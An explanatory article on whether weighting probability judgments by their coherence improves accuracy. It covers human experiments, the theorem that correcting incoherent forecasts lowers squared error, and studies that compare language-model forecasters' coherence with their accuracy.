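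Plain averaging is harder to beat on this task because people's errors can cancel. If the correct answer is 0.80, for example, one person's 0.70 and another's 0.90 average to it. The baseline was a plain average of corrected answers, so averaging had already removed some of the error. Weighting still reduced the remaining mean absolute error, by 38.0 percent at most, in groups of 100 with the linear difference function, β = 10 and same-set scores.

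Like the 21.4 percent, the 38 percent is the best of thousands of combinations. It also comes from a task in which accuracy is scored by conformity to the rules of probability, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster asked about an election or a war can't calculate the right answer from a list of given numbers. Skill with probability is all that a judge needs in this task, so the weights shouldn't be expected to help as much with forecasts of real events.

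Weighting did not help in the analysts' experiment, even though its correct answers also followed from the rules of probability, so the type of task cannot fully explain the difference. The analysts faced a harder calculation with twelve pieces of evidence, and even after correction their answers did little to identify the most likely tribe. If nearly everyone is guessing, the more coherent guesses need not be more accurate.

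Other-set scores worked better on Turtle Island than on general knowledge. For Turtle Island, the researchers weighted each participant's conditional probabilities by the coherence of their unconditional ones, and vice versa. This reduced the average error in most cases, but it was much less effective than using same-set scores. Someone who can work out one of these probabilities can probably work out the others, whereas knowing about the moon landing is little help with another trivia question.

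### Four people who always answered 0.5

In Turtle Island, adding judges beyond a certain group size made the weighted groups slightly less accurate, which is a clear failure because more judges should not reduce accuracy. The effect was most visible among participants who had received the species and gene rates. With β = 100, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, though they still beat equal weighting.

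Collins and colleagues examined the simulated groups individually and found that going from 25 to 100 members slightly increased the number of very accurate groups, with errors below 0.05, but caused a larger increase in the number with errors between 0.20 and 0.25. They traced these less accurate groups to four participants, in three of Wu and colleagues' four experiments, who had answered 0.5 to everything.

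Such answers, all 0.5, are perfectly coherent because they satisfy Bayes' theorem. If both species are equally common and half of each carries form E, then half of all turtles carry it, and a turtle with form E is equally likely to belong to either species. The participants who gave these answers had a mean absolute error of about 0.25 but received the highest weights. The additivity check in the general-knowledge task would have flagged them.

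Only four of the 2,858 participants always answered 0.5, but they can still affect the results because large groups are more likely to include one, and strong weights give that person a great deal of influence. Wu and colleagues' participants fall into eight pools of about 360 on average, one for each experiment and type of information. If a pool contains one person who always answers 0.5, a random group of 25 will include that person about 7 percent of the time and a group of 100 about 24 percent of the time. With β = 100, even slightly incoherent judges get almost no weight, so the person who always answers 0.5 shares influence only with others who are perfectly coherent. If there are none, the group's answer is close to 0.5 on every question.

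Weaker weights limit the damage because they leave some influence with people who made small mistakes. On Turtle Island, the exponential function did best either with β = 10 in large groups or with β = 100 in groups of roughly 10 to 25. Collins and colleagues prefer that function overall because its results changed more predictably as they varied β and group size. The linear difference function discards the least coherent member, which reduces accuracy in a small group. The rank function was sometimes too severe even at its mildest setting.

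A user can also remove people who give the same answer to every question. Collins and colleagues recommend this but doubt that it is enough, and it could remove people who answer 0.5 because they sometimes believe that is the right probability. It also wouldn't catch a student who is certain that Aldrin was the first man on the moon. That student gives Armstrong 0, Aldrin 1 and "either" 1, which is just as coherent as the correct set of answers. If three students in a group are certain of Armstrong and one is certain of Aldrin, all four tie as the most coherent, and the strongest weights produce a probability of 0.75 for Armstrong, or 0.25 if the numbers are reversed.

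## Why would coherence say anything about accuracy?

Two arguments connect coherence with accuracy. The first is a theorem that replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones always lowers their total squared error. This justifies correcting answers, but not trusting one judge more than another. The second argument, which supports weighting, assumes that judges whose answers conflict also tend to make larger errors that don't cause conflicts.

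### The guarantee and its proof

De Finetti studied the question for squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved the result for a wide family of accuracy measures. The proof for squared error takes a few lines.

Let p be a judge's answers, y the nearest coherent set of answers, and o the outcomes, with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. We write |a − b|² for the sum of the squared differences between lists a and b, so |p − y|² = ι². The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries.

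1. The outcomes o are themselves a coherent set, because a distribution that gives probability 1 to what actually happens would produce them.
2. Any mixture of two coherent sets is coherent, so moving from y a small fraction t of the way towards o gives another coherent set. It can't be closer to p than y is, so ι² ≤ |p − y − t(o − y)|² = ι² − 2t(p − y)·(o − y) + t²|o − y|².
3. Subtracting ι², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves (p − y)·(o − y) ≤ 0.
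4. Therefore |p − o|² = |p − y|² + |y − o|² − 2(p − y)·(o − y) ≥ ι² + |y − o|².

The left side is the judge's total squared error, and |y − o|² is the error after correction. Correction therefore lowers the total by at least ι², whichever events happen.

Sam's answers about the election have an ι² of 0.03. Correcting them lowers the total squared error from 0.57 to 0.54 if Adams wins and from 0.77 to 0.74 if Adams loses. The drop equals ι² here because the rule is an equation. When the rule is an inequality, the drop can be larger. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F that must happen whenever E does. The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 and 0.75, and ι² is 0.08. Correction lowers the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but by 0.48 if only F happens.

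The theorem covers every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Hess and Levine quantify the result by showing that the score improves by at least the forecaster's incoherence, provided incoherence is measured with a distance that matches the scoring rule. Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens that assumption.

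The guarantee fails for absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Correcting Tess's answers from 0.20, 0.20 and 0.85 to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.70 raises their total absolute error by 0.15, whoever wins the election. Collins and colleagues measured absolute error, so the theorem doesn't ensure that correction reduced the error they measured.

### The total can fall while one answer gets worse

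The guarantee applies to the sum over the whole set of answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, so the nearest coherent answers are both 0.45.

If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, correction improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and correction spoils it:

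| | Wins by at least 1% | Wins by at least 5% | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Stated | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Corrected | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.025 |

The total still falls, because true probabilities are coherent and so the proof also works with them in place of the outcomes. But someone who only needs the first forecast is worse off. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a correction should account for which forecast has the better reasoning behind it, and they train a language model to do that.

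The guaranteed gain is also small. The Brier score is an average over the answers, so for n answers it falls by at least ι²/n. Sam's score falls from 0.19 to 0.18 if Adams wins. If a judge could become coherent without moving any answer by more than 0.01, the guaranteed fall is at most 0.0001.

More importantly for weighting, the theorem compares a judge's answers only with the corrected version of the same answers, so it doesn't rank different judges. If Adams loses, Sam's uncorrected answers have a total squared error of 0.77, while Ruth's coherent ones have 1.04. The theorem doesn't rank judges after correction either, because their answers are then all coherent, and Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent set of answers beats a different coherent set in every outcome.

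### Errors that ι can see and errors that it can't

A simple model shows what would have to be true for weighting to work. It is a derivation from assumptions, not an experimental finding.

Suppose the true probabilities in the election are 0.50 for Adams, 0.20 for Brown and 0.70 for "Adams or Brown". Sam's answers of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 are then off by 0, +0.20 and −0.10. These errors are the sum of two parts:

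(0, 0.20, −0.10) = (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) + (−0.10, 0.10, 0).

The first part breaks the addition rule. It is what makes Sam incoherent, and correction removes it. The second part keeps the rule, because it takes 0.10 from Adams, gives it to Brown and leaves the total for the pair unchanged. No check on Sam's answers could reveal it. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up:

total squared error = ι² + invisible error.

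| Judge | Total squared error | Visible part, ι² | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Sam | 0.0500 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| Tess | 0.1125 | 0.0675 | 0.0450 |

Coherence weighting averages the corrected answers, which contain only the invisible part of the error, so it works only if ι predicts errors it does not measure. In this example, giving Tess less weight makes sense. But Ruth and Sam are equally accurate after correction, and the exponential function with β = 10 would still give Ruth more than five times Sam's weight.

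The prediction works if each judge's errors are independent, normally distributed noise with the same typical size σ on every question, and σ differs between judges. Such noise is equally likely in every direction, so with n answers and k independent rules, the expected visible error is kσ² and the expected invisible error is (n − k)σ². ι²/k therefore estimates the judge's σ², and a high ι is a sign of large invisible errors too.

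With a single rule, the estimate is very rough. A judge with twice as much noise as another will look more coherent about 30 percent of the time (the exact figure is (2/π) arctan ½). With ten independent rules, this falls to about 2 percent.

The number of rules also determines how strong the weights should be. The table gives the expected squared error of a two-person group after correction, when one judge is twice as noisy as the other. The quieter judge alone would have an error of 1, and the noisier judge 4.

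| How to split the weight | One rule | Ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| All of it to whoever looks more coherent | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| The best fixed split favouring whoever looks more coherent | 1.17 (62 to 38) | 0.83 (79 to 21) |
| The best split if the noise levels were known (80 to 20) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one rule, trusting only the more coherent judge is considerably worse than plain averaging, even though coherence carries information. Mildly favoring that judge is slightly better than plain averaging. With ten rules, weighting strongly by coherence is safe, and the gain is close to the maximum.

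Asking a judge about ten unrelated topics is an easy way to get ten rules, but it helps only if the judge is about equally noisy on all of them. The students who answered general-knowledge questions don't seem to have been equally noisy across topics, since their coherence on 59 topics poorly predicted their accuracy on the sixtieth.

The argument fails if the main error is a shared bias that leaves each judge's answers coherent. Suppose a misleading poll leads every judge to answer 0.65, 0.05 and 0.70. These answers add up correctly, so every judge has an ι of zero and the weights are equal. No other weights would help, because all the judges have made the same mistake. If each judge's answers also contain some noise, weighting can reduce the noise but not the bias. Language models that learned from similar text may well share such errors.

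### Do noisier judges make less coherent and less accurate forecasts?

The best test of the noise argument is a poker study, *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*. It asked 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts to estimate how many of 1,000 three-card deals would fit various descriptions, such as three cards of the same suit. The descriptions came in groups of three that covered every possible deal without overlapping, so each group of estimates should have added up to 1,000. Participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn.

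The researchers always compared a person's coherence on one group of questions with the same person's accuracy on another. When both scores come from the same answers, they can be correlated even for people who know nothing, because ι² is part of the total squared error. When the researchers simulated random answers to an earlier survey about snooker matches, two of its three measures of coherence correlated with accuracy, at about 0.19 and 0.24.

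In the poker experiment, 68 of the 90 correlations between coherence and accuracy were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. Experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other participants, but the link also held among novices. Adjusting for how often people had recently played hardly changed it. The researchers suspect that mental capacity or effort explains the link better than expertise does.

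Their explanation is a version of the noise argument. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a number of cases and counting how many fit. Someone who draws ten cases will usually be both more accurate and more coherent than someone who draws one. The model also explains why some earlier studies found no correlation between coherence and accuracy. For a survey that asked 125 economists about prostate cancer, it predicts a correlation of only 0.09, which a study of that size had a 21 percent chance of detecting.

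Expertise can also improve accuracy without affecting coherence. The researchers cite a study in which more expert doctors gave more accurate estimates but no more coherent ones. They suggest that expertise can bring a person's underlying probabilities closer to the truth without increasing the number of cases the person considers. That would reduce only the part of the error that doesn't affect coherence, so weighting by coherence wouldn't give more expert people more weight.

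The sampling model also provides a counterexample to weighting by coherence. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people deliberately give up some coherence to be more accurate. Counting alone produces extreme answers when the sample is small, so a sensible judge moves the answer towards 0.5. If M of N imagined cases fit, the judge answers (M + 1)/(N + 2) instead of M/N.

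Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, exactly one of them must happen, and two judges imagine the same ten cases. One judge counts cases and gives four answers that always add up to 1. The other judge is incoherent, with answers that always add up to 14/12, or about 1.17, but has a lower expected squared error per answer (0.0148 compared with 0.0188). Correction reduces the incoherent judge's error to 0.0130, yet at β = 10 that judge gets less than half of the other's weight. Coherence is therefore a better guide to accuracy when judges use the same method and differ in how carefully they apply it than when they use different methods.

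### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Noise doesn't describe the moon-landing questions very well, because a student who knows that Armstrong was first has the right answer rather than a less noisy estimate. Collins and colleagues propose two ways coherence can be related to accuracy, and one is based on this kind of knowledge.

On the causal route, a judge has to apply the rules of probability to get the right answer. In the turtle task, for example, the supplied numbers determine the answer, so any wrong answer conflicts with them. An incoherence score that treats those numbers as fixed can measure all of the error, but one that only checks whether the judge's own answers are consistent with each other misses some errors.

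The diagnostic explanation is that coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows who walked on the moon first will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "either". These answers are coherent because they are correct, even if the person has never heard of additivity. Someone who doesn't know has to guess, and their guesses are often inconsistent with each other.

Most tasks require both knowledge of the subject and skill in applying the rules of probability. Someone who is sure that Armstrong was the first person on the moon can use those rules to work out that Aldrin was not. Collins and colleagues expect both to matter in forecasting, which requires knowledge of what affects the outcome and some skill in combining that knowledge.

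However, the diagnostic route is probably weaker for forecasts than for facts. A person who knows a fact can repeat it after any number of other questions, but a well-informed forecaster who gives a candidate a 60 percent chance has no fixed answer to repeat and may say 55 or 65 percent the next time. Knowledgeable forecasters will therefore often be a little incoherent, and small differences in ι will be weaker evidence of who is well informed.

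### Why the routes call for opposite ways of asking

If the causal route matters most, the questions should make coherence as easy as possible. Collins and colleagues suggest grouping related questions and presenting the information so that the logical relations are obvious. This helps people who understand the rules apply them correctly, but Collins and colleagues don't expect it to change other people's answers.

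If the diagnostic route matters most, related questions should be far apart, so that people who don't know the answer are rarely coherent. Suppose 30 of 100 people know a fact and always answer coherently. If the related questions appear together and half of the other 70 give coherent answers, 65 people look coherent and 46 percent of them know the fact. If the questions are far apart and only a tenth of the 70 are coherent by chance, 37 people look coherent and 81 percent of them know the fact. This is how Collins and colleagues explain why spacing helped in the students' data.

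Asking a language model each question in a separate session is the equivalent of spacing. Andrews and Sarkar did this in their main tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that its forecasts of stock returns were incoherent. When they asked about all 14 events for the next day in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. A model given all the questions at once can make its numbers add up even if its forecast is poor, so coherence in a joint query is weaker evidence of knowledge. When a model has to calculate the answer from given numbers, a joint query may be better.

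### Coherent for the wrong reasons

The diagnostic route assumes that people who don't know the answer will usually be incoherent. Incidental coherence violates that assumption, and spacing out the questions doesn't prevent it, because someone can answer 0.5 to everything no matter how far apart the questions are.

AI systems can fail in the same way. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that assign probabilities to answers to questions about a text, such as which team should handle a customer's request. The benchmark applies 50 coherence rules to 240 invented cases, and a model passes a test if it violates the rule by no more than 0.05. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignores the text and gives every available answer the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy of 39.8 percent was no better than chance. An ensemble that set its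 weights by this score would give the dummy model the largest weight.

Like a person who always answers 0.5, the dummy passes every test that compares a yes-or-no question with its negation, but it fails some other tests. Given three options, it assigns each a probability of one third. If a new question merges two of those options, it assigns the merged option one half instead of the two thirds that coherence requires.

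Letting people skip questions may also help, since those who have no idea of the answer don't have to write 0.5. Collins and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting people choose their questions made the group more accurate.

A coherence check doesn't catch people who are certain of something false, such as the student who is sure that Aldrin was first. That student's error is the largest possible for a coherent set of answers that gets the "either" question right, and the check detects none of it. A second student gives Armstrong 0.80, Aldrin 0.30 and "either" 0.90, which is nearly right but slightly incoherent. At β = 10, the second student gets less than a third of the first one's weight. A plain average of their corrected answers gives Armstrong a probability of 0.37, and the coherence-weighted average gives 0.18.

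Collins and colleagues suggest that asking the same question more than once could expose people who are coherent but not knowledgeable, because knowledgeable people should repeat their answers more reliably. This would catch lucky guessers, but it would miss a student who is wrongly certain that the answer is Aldrin, or someone who answers 0.5 out of habit, because both would repeat their answers.

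Such people do the most harm on a question with a popular misconception. If 30 of 100 people know the answer, 50 are certain of the wrong one, and 20 have doubts, strong coherence weights would discard the 20 and give the misconception most of the weight.

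## Are more coherent language models better forecasters?

More coherent language models are better forecasters on average. In five comparisons published between 2024 and 2026, the correlation between the coherence of a model's probabilities and its accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to above 0.9. But those comparisons rank whole models, and it is harder to use coherence to find the better answer to a particular question, as coherence weighting must.

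### Early tests without outcomes

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in AI systems whose answers nobody can check. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models and tested whether the answers followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Rewording a question must not change the answer. Forecasts of a total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, must not fall from one year to a later one. The answers must also satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

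| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals that only grow or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers repeated identical questions and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on the rewording test. The stronger model did better on every rule, though only slightly on Bayes' rule.

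Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the errors had a pattern. They asked two GPT and two Llama models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero. Sums with more added than subtracted terms came out too high, and they rose further as the difference grew, as they do for people.

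The Bayesian Sampler, in which judges pull their answers towards 0.5, predicts this. If a judge imagines ten cases, the average answer is 10/12 of the underlying probability plus 1/12. In the sum above, the underlying probabilities cancel but one 1/12 remains, so the sum is about 0.083 instead of 0. Asking again doesn't remove this kind of incoherence, because the pull is the same each time. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

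Both studies asked mostly about events that had not yet happened, so neither could tell whether the more coherent model was the better forecaster.

### Ten checks against known outcomes

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions with known outcomes. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

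GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions. It could turn a question about A into one about "not A", or combine questions about A and B into one about "A and B", "A or B" or "B, given A". Pairing questions at random produces absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated candidate pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call removed sets whose wording didn't match the intended logic. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query.

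The researchers scored violations in two ways. Their arbitrage measure differs from the arbitrage profit of Andrews and Sarkar, which caps the total stake. Here the price moves as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from a to b earns log b − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The bettor moves the prices to 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.010 either way. For an event at p and its opposite at q, the guaranteed gain is

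−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.10, but this pair's score is 0.057 because the score uses logarithms, which give more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when its score is 0.01 or more.

The second measure, which they call frequentist, allows for noise. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Its answers would rarely add up exactly. For an event and its opposite, the measure is

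|p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A check fails if the violation is larger than such a simulator would produce about 99 percent of the time. The pair 0.50 and 0.59 just passes.

Paleka and colleagues describe 15 forecasters using OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models from 2024, some with a chain of thought and some without. They left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. The table gives the correlation between each violation measure and the Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by always answering 0.5.

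| Check | Site questions: arbitrage | Site questions: frequentist | News questions: arbitrage | News questions: frequentist | Always 0.5 passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | Yes |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Yes |
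| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | No |
| P(A) as the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | Yes |
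| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | |

How well coherence predicted accuracy depended heavily on the check used. The simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, predicted accuracy fairly well on the site questions, but on the news questions the models that did better on it were less accurate. The two checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions.

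Incidental coherence may explain part of this. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 fails only three of the ten checks, one of them because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Those three checks had the highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions.

The individual figures are uncertain, however. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8, and the 0.92 is the highest of 40. Paleka and colleagues also cite a study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency across rewordings and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model can be consistent on that test by repeating the same falsehood each time.

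### Fifteen models and the next day's return

Andrews and Sarkar used a narrower task with a much stricter test. They chose 100 stock-and-date combinations from August to December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the stock's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges form 14 events (four single ranges, six pairs and four triples), excluding the impossible and certain events. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

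The 14 events are all the events one can build from the four ranges, so the arbitrage profit on them tests every logical implication at once, whereas Paleka and colleagues tested only selected ones.

| | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 15 models | 0.002 | 0.197 |
| Highest of the 15 models | 0.199 | 0.216 |
| Pairs of models that the measure separated | 101 of 105 | 32 of 105 |

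The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent and Mistral Small 3.2 the least.

The Brier scores are close together because nobody can forecast a day's return very well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve exactly but nothing else about the next day's return would expect a score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. Accuracy here mostly means knowing how often returns fall into each range and reporting those frequencies without mistakes, which is quite different from judging an election or a war.

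Some of the correlation is also automatic, because both scores come from the same answers. Mistral's profit of 0.199 means that, on average, at least one of its 14 answers has to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. By the theorem that correction lowers total squared error, this incoherence adds at least 0.003 to Mistral's Brier score, and it would add about 0.040 if all 14 answers had to move that far. The gap between the best and worst models is 0.019, so incoherence itself could account for anything from a small part of the gap to all of it.

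Less coherent models do make worse uncorrected forecasts, so the correlation is useful to someone choosing a model to use without correction. But coherence weighting averages corrected answers, and correction has already removed the part of the error that comes from incoherence. A better test would compare each model's incoherence with the Brier score of its corrected forecasts, or with its accuracy on different questions, as the poker study did with people.

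Arbitrage profit separates 101 of the 105 pairs of models, so it is a precise measure, as it must be with a hundredfold range. But this doesn't show that it measures forecasting ability, since the average length of a model's answers might separate all 105 pairs.

Several of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates. A model that had memorized the returns would be coherent and accurate without forecasting anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives such leaks as a general reason to distrust accuracy results in this field. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B before the first forecast date, so its results don't have this problem.

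### How the prompt changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. In the standard set-up, its profit was small on average but reached at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days, whereas rounding could explain at most 0.00005.

| Change to the standard question | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then use judgment | Rose sharply |
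| Name the company | Rose slightly |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose sharply |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Fell |
| Ask about two events without a close logical link together | Rose |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell almost to zero |
| Average up to five answers | Fell slightly |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually rose, up to about tenfold |

The remarks came as a note from the person who wanted the forecast. The two most damaging were "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Even a mention of that morning's coffee had a significant effect.

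A number could do this when each question has its own session. If the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probability of an event rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the probability of its opposite stays at 0.70, and the two add up to 1.04. The model can't reconcile the two answers because it never receives both questions together.

The model was less coherent when it was given a relevant headline, even though it then had more information. This fits poorly with the idea that coherence is a sign of knowledge. Perhaps the model weighed the headline differently in each session. In an ensemble where only some members have access to news, coherence weights could favour the members that know least.

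Arbitrage profit also rose when the events were more closely linked. When the researchers showed the model two stocks and added 16 questions about both returns, such as whether both would fall in the lowest range, the profit rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the standard set-up. But extra questions cannot lower arbitrage profit, since the bettor can ignore them, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with eight events in each set. Four were the ranges for one stock and four were joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events split one range into all its parts, so their probabilities should add up to that of the range. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges. Linking raised the profit by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days.

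Even this comparison mixes two effects. The linked sets contain one more equation, so they can expose existing conflicts. That helps in designing a coherence test, but it means scores from different question sets aren't comparable.

Forecasts for a single day two, five or ten years ahead had profits of 0.007 to 0.008, roughly four times the next-day figure. Coherence scores are most attractive for such distant questions, because the forecasts' accuracy can't be scored for years. For the same reason, nobody can yet check whether coherence still correlates with accuracy over those time spans.

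An ensemble's members therefore need identical questions in an identical format. A stray remark changed one model's profit by as much as a real difference between models might. Andrews and Sarkar add that they haven't shown their ranking of the 15 models would hold under a different prompt.

### When a second model judges the consistency

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compared nine research agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. Each agent searched a frozen copy of the web for several minutes before giving a probability. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and Brier scores separated 22. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both measures, and one on Claude Sonnet 5 ranked last on both.

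A reviewing model looks for conflicts among an agent's forecasts and revises them, and the score is the average number of percentage points it moves per question. This doesn't measure coherence in the sense of obeying the rules of probability. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives 8 percent to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine, and 7 percent to an invasion of Austria. Those forecasts break no rule, but they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria, which is absurd. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.04.

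Judging that Austria is an unlikely target requires some knowledge of Europe, so the reviewer's own knowledge can affect the score. If the reviewer were a good forecaster and simply moved every forecast towards its own, ignoring consistency, the agents it moved least would still tend to be the most accurate, and the correlation would look just as strong. The revised forecasts were more accurate for all nine agents, but that could be expected whether the reviewer was correcting inconsistencies or adding its own knowledge.

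One way to tell them apart would be to show the reviewer each forecast without the related ones. If the reviewer still moved the forecasts just as far, the score would be measuring disagreement with the reviewer, not inconsistency. FutureSearch also has a stake in the answer, because the review is a step in its own forecasting system.

### Why frontier models pass some checks and fail others

FutureSearch says that frontier agents rarely fail plain logical checks outright. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on real forecasting events, likewise found that most did very well on two such checks. One involved events where only one of several outcomes could happen, and the other involved price thresholds, where a bitcoin price above $220,000 could not be likelier than one above $200,000. Yet Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in every model family they tested.

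Much of the conflict comes from the different thresholds. An arbitrage profit of 0.002 means that the model could become coherent without changing any answer by more than 0.002, so its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to within 0.004 of 1. Paleka and colleagues would fail a pair of probabilities around 0.5 only if their sum missed 1 by about 0.10. GPT-OSS-120B would typically pass that check and still have a measurable arbitrage profit. Mistral Small 3.2 would do poorly under either standard.

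Coherence also depends on how the questions are asked. The bitcoin prices belong to one forecasting event, so a model probably sees them together, and Andrews and Sarkar's own result for joint questions shows how much that helps. But recent models can still fail simple checks. For raw forecasts by GPT-5.1, Yuan and colleagues report a squared error of 0.047 on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. If that is an average over pairs, the typical pair missed by about 0.2.

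A newer study shows where stronger models still fail. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records from which they had to infer a hidden fact. In one item, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The model gives separate answers for the chance that the plant closes, the chance that the Gazette is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The answers should fit together like the correct ones:

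0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent. When the items were calculations with every number supplied, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The models' probabilities for the possible hidden facts also typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. But when the records described reliability only in words and the claim had several linked parts, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

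Simple coherence checks may soon be no help in telling which frontier model is better, because the models will all pass. Harder checks, which use conditional probabilities or facts that the model must infer, still distinguish between models.

### Coherence or general ability?

Across Potash's seven models, the rank correlation between average gap and average error is about 0.85. For the 21 small models in JevBench, Feng found a rank correlation of 0.69 between coherence and the Brier score (with the sign reversed, so a positive value means more coherent models were more accurate). The ranges below are rough 95 percent intervals calculated from the number of models.

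| Comparison | Models or agents | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, all checks combined | At most 14 | 0.49 to 0.85 | −0.05 to 0.95 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 | 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| FutureSearch | 9 | 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| Potash | 7 | 0.85 | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| Feng, all models | 21 | 0.69 | 0.34 to 0.87 |
| Feng, text-generating models only | 14 | 0.48 | −0.10 to 0.82 |

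These ranges are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, when many are versions of one another or the same model with different settings.

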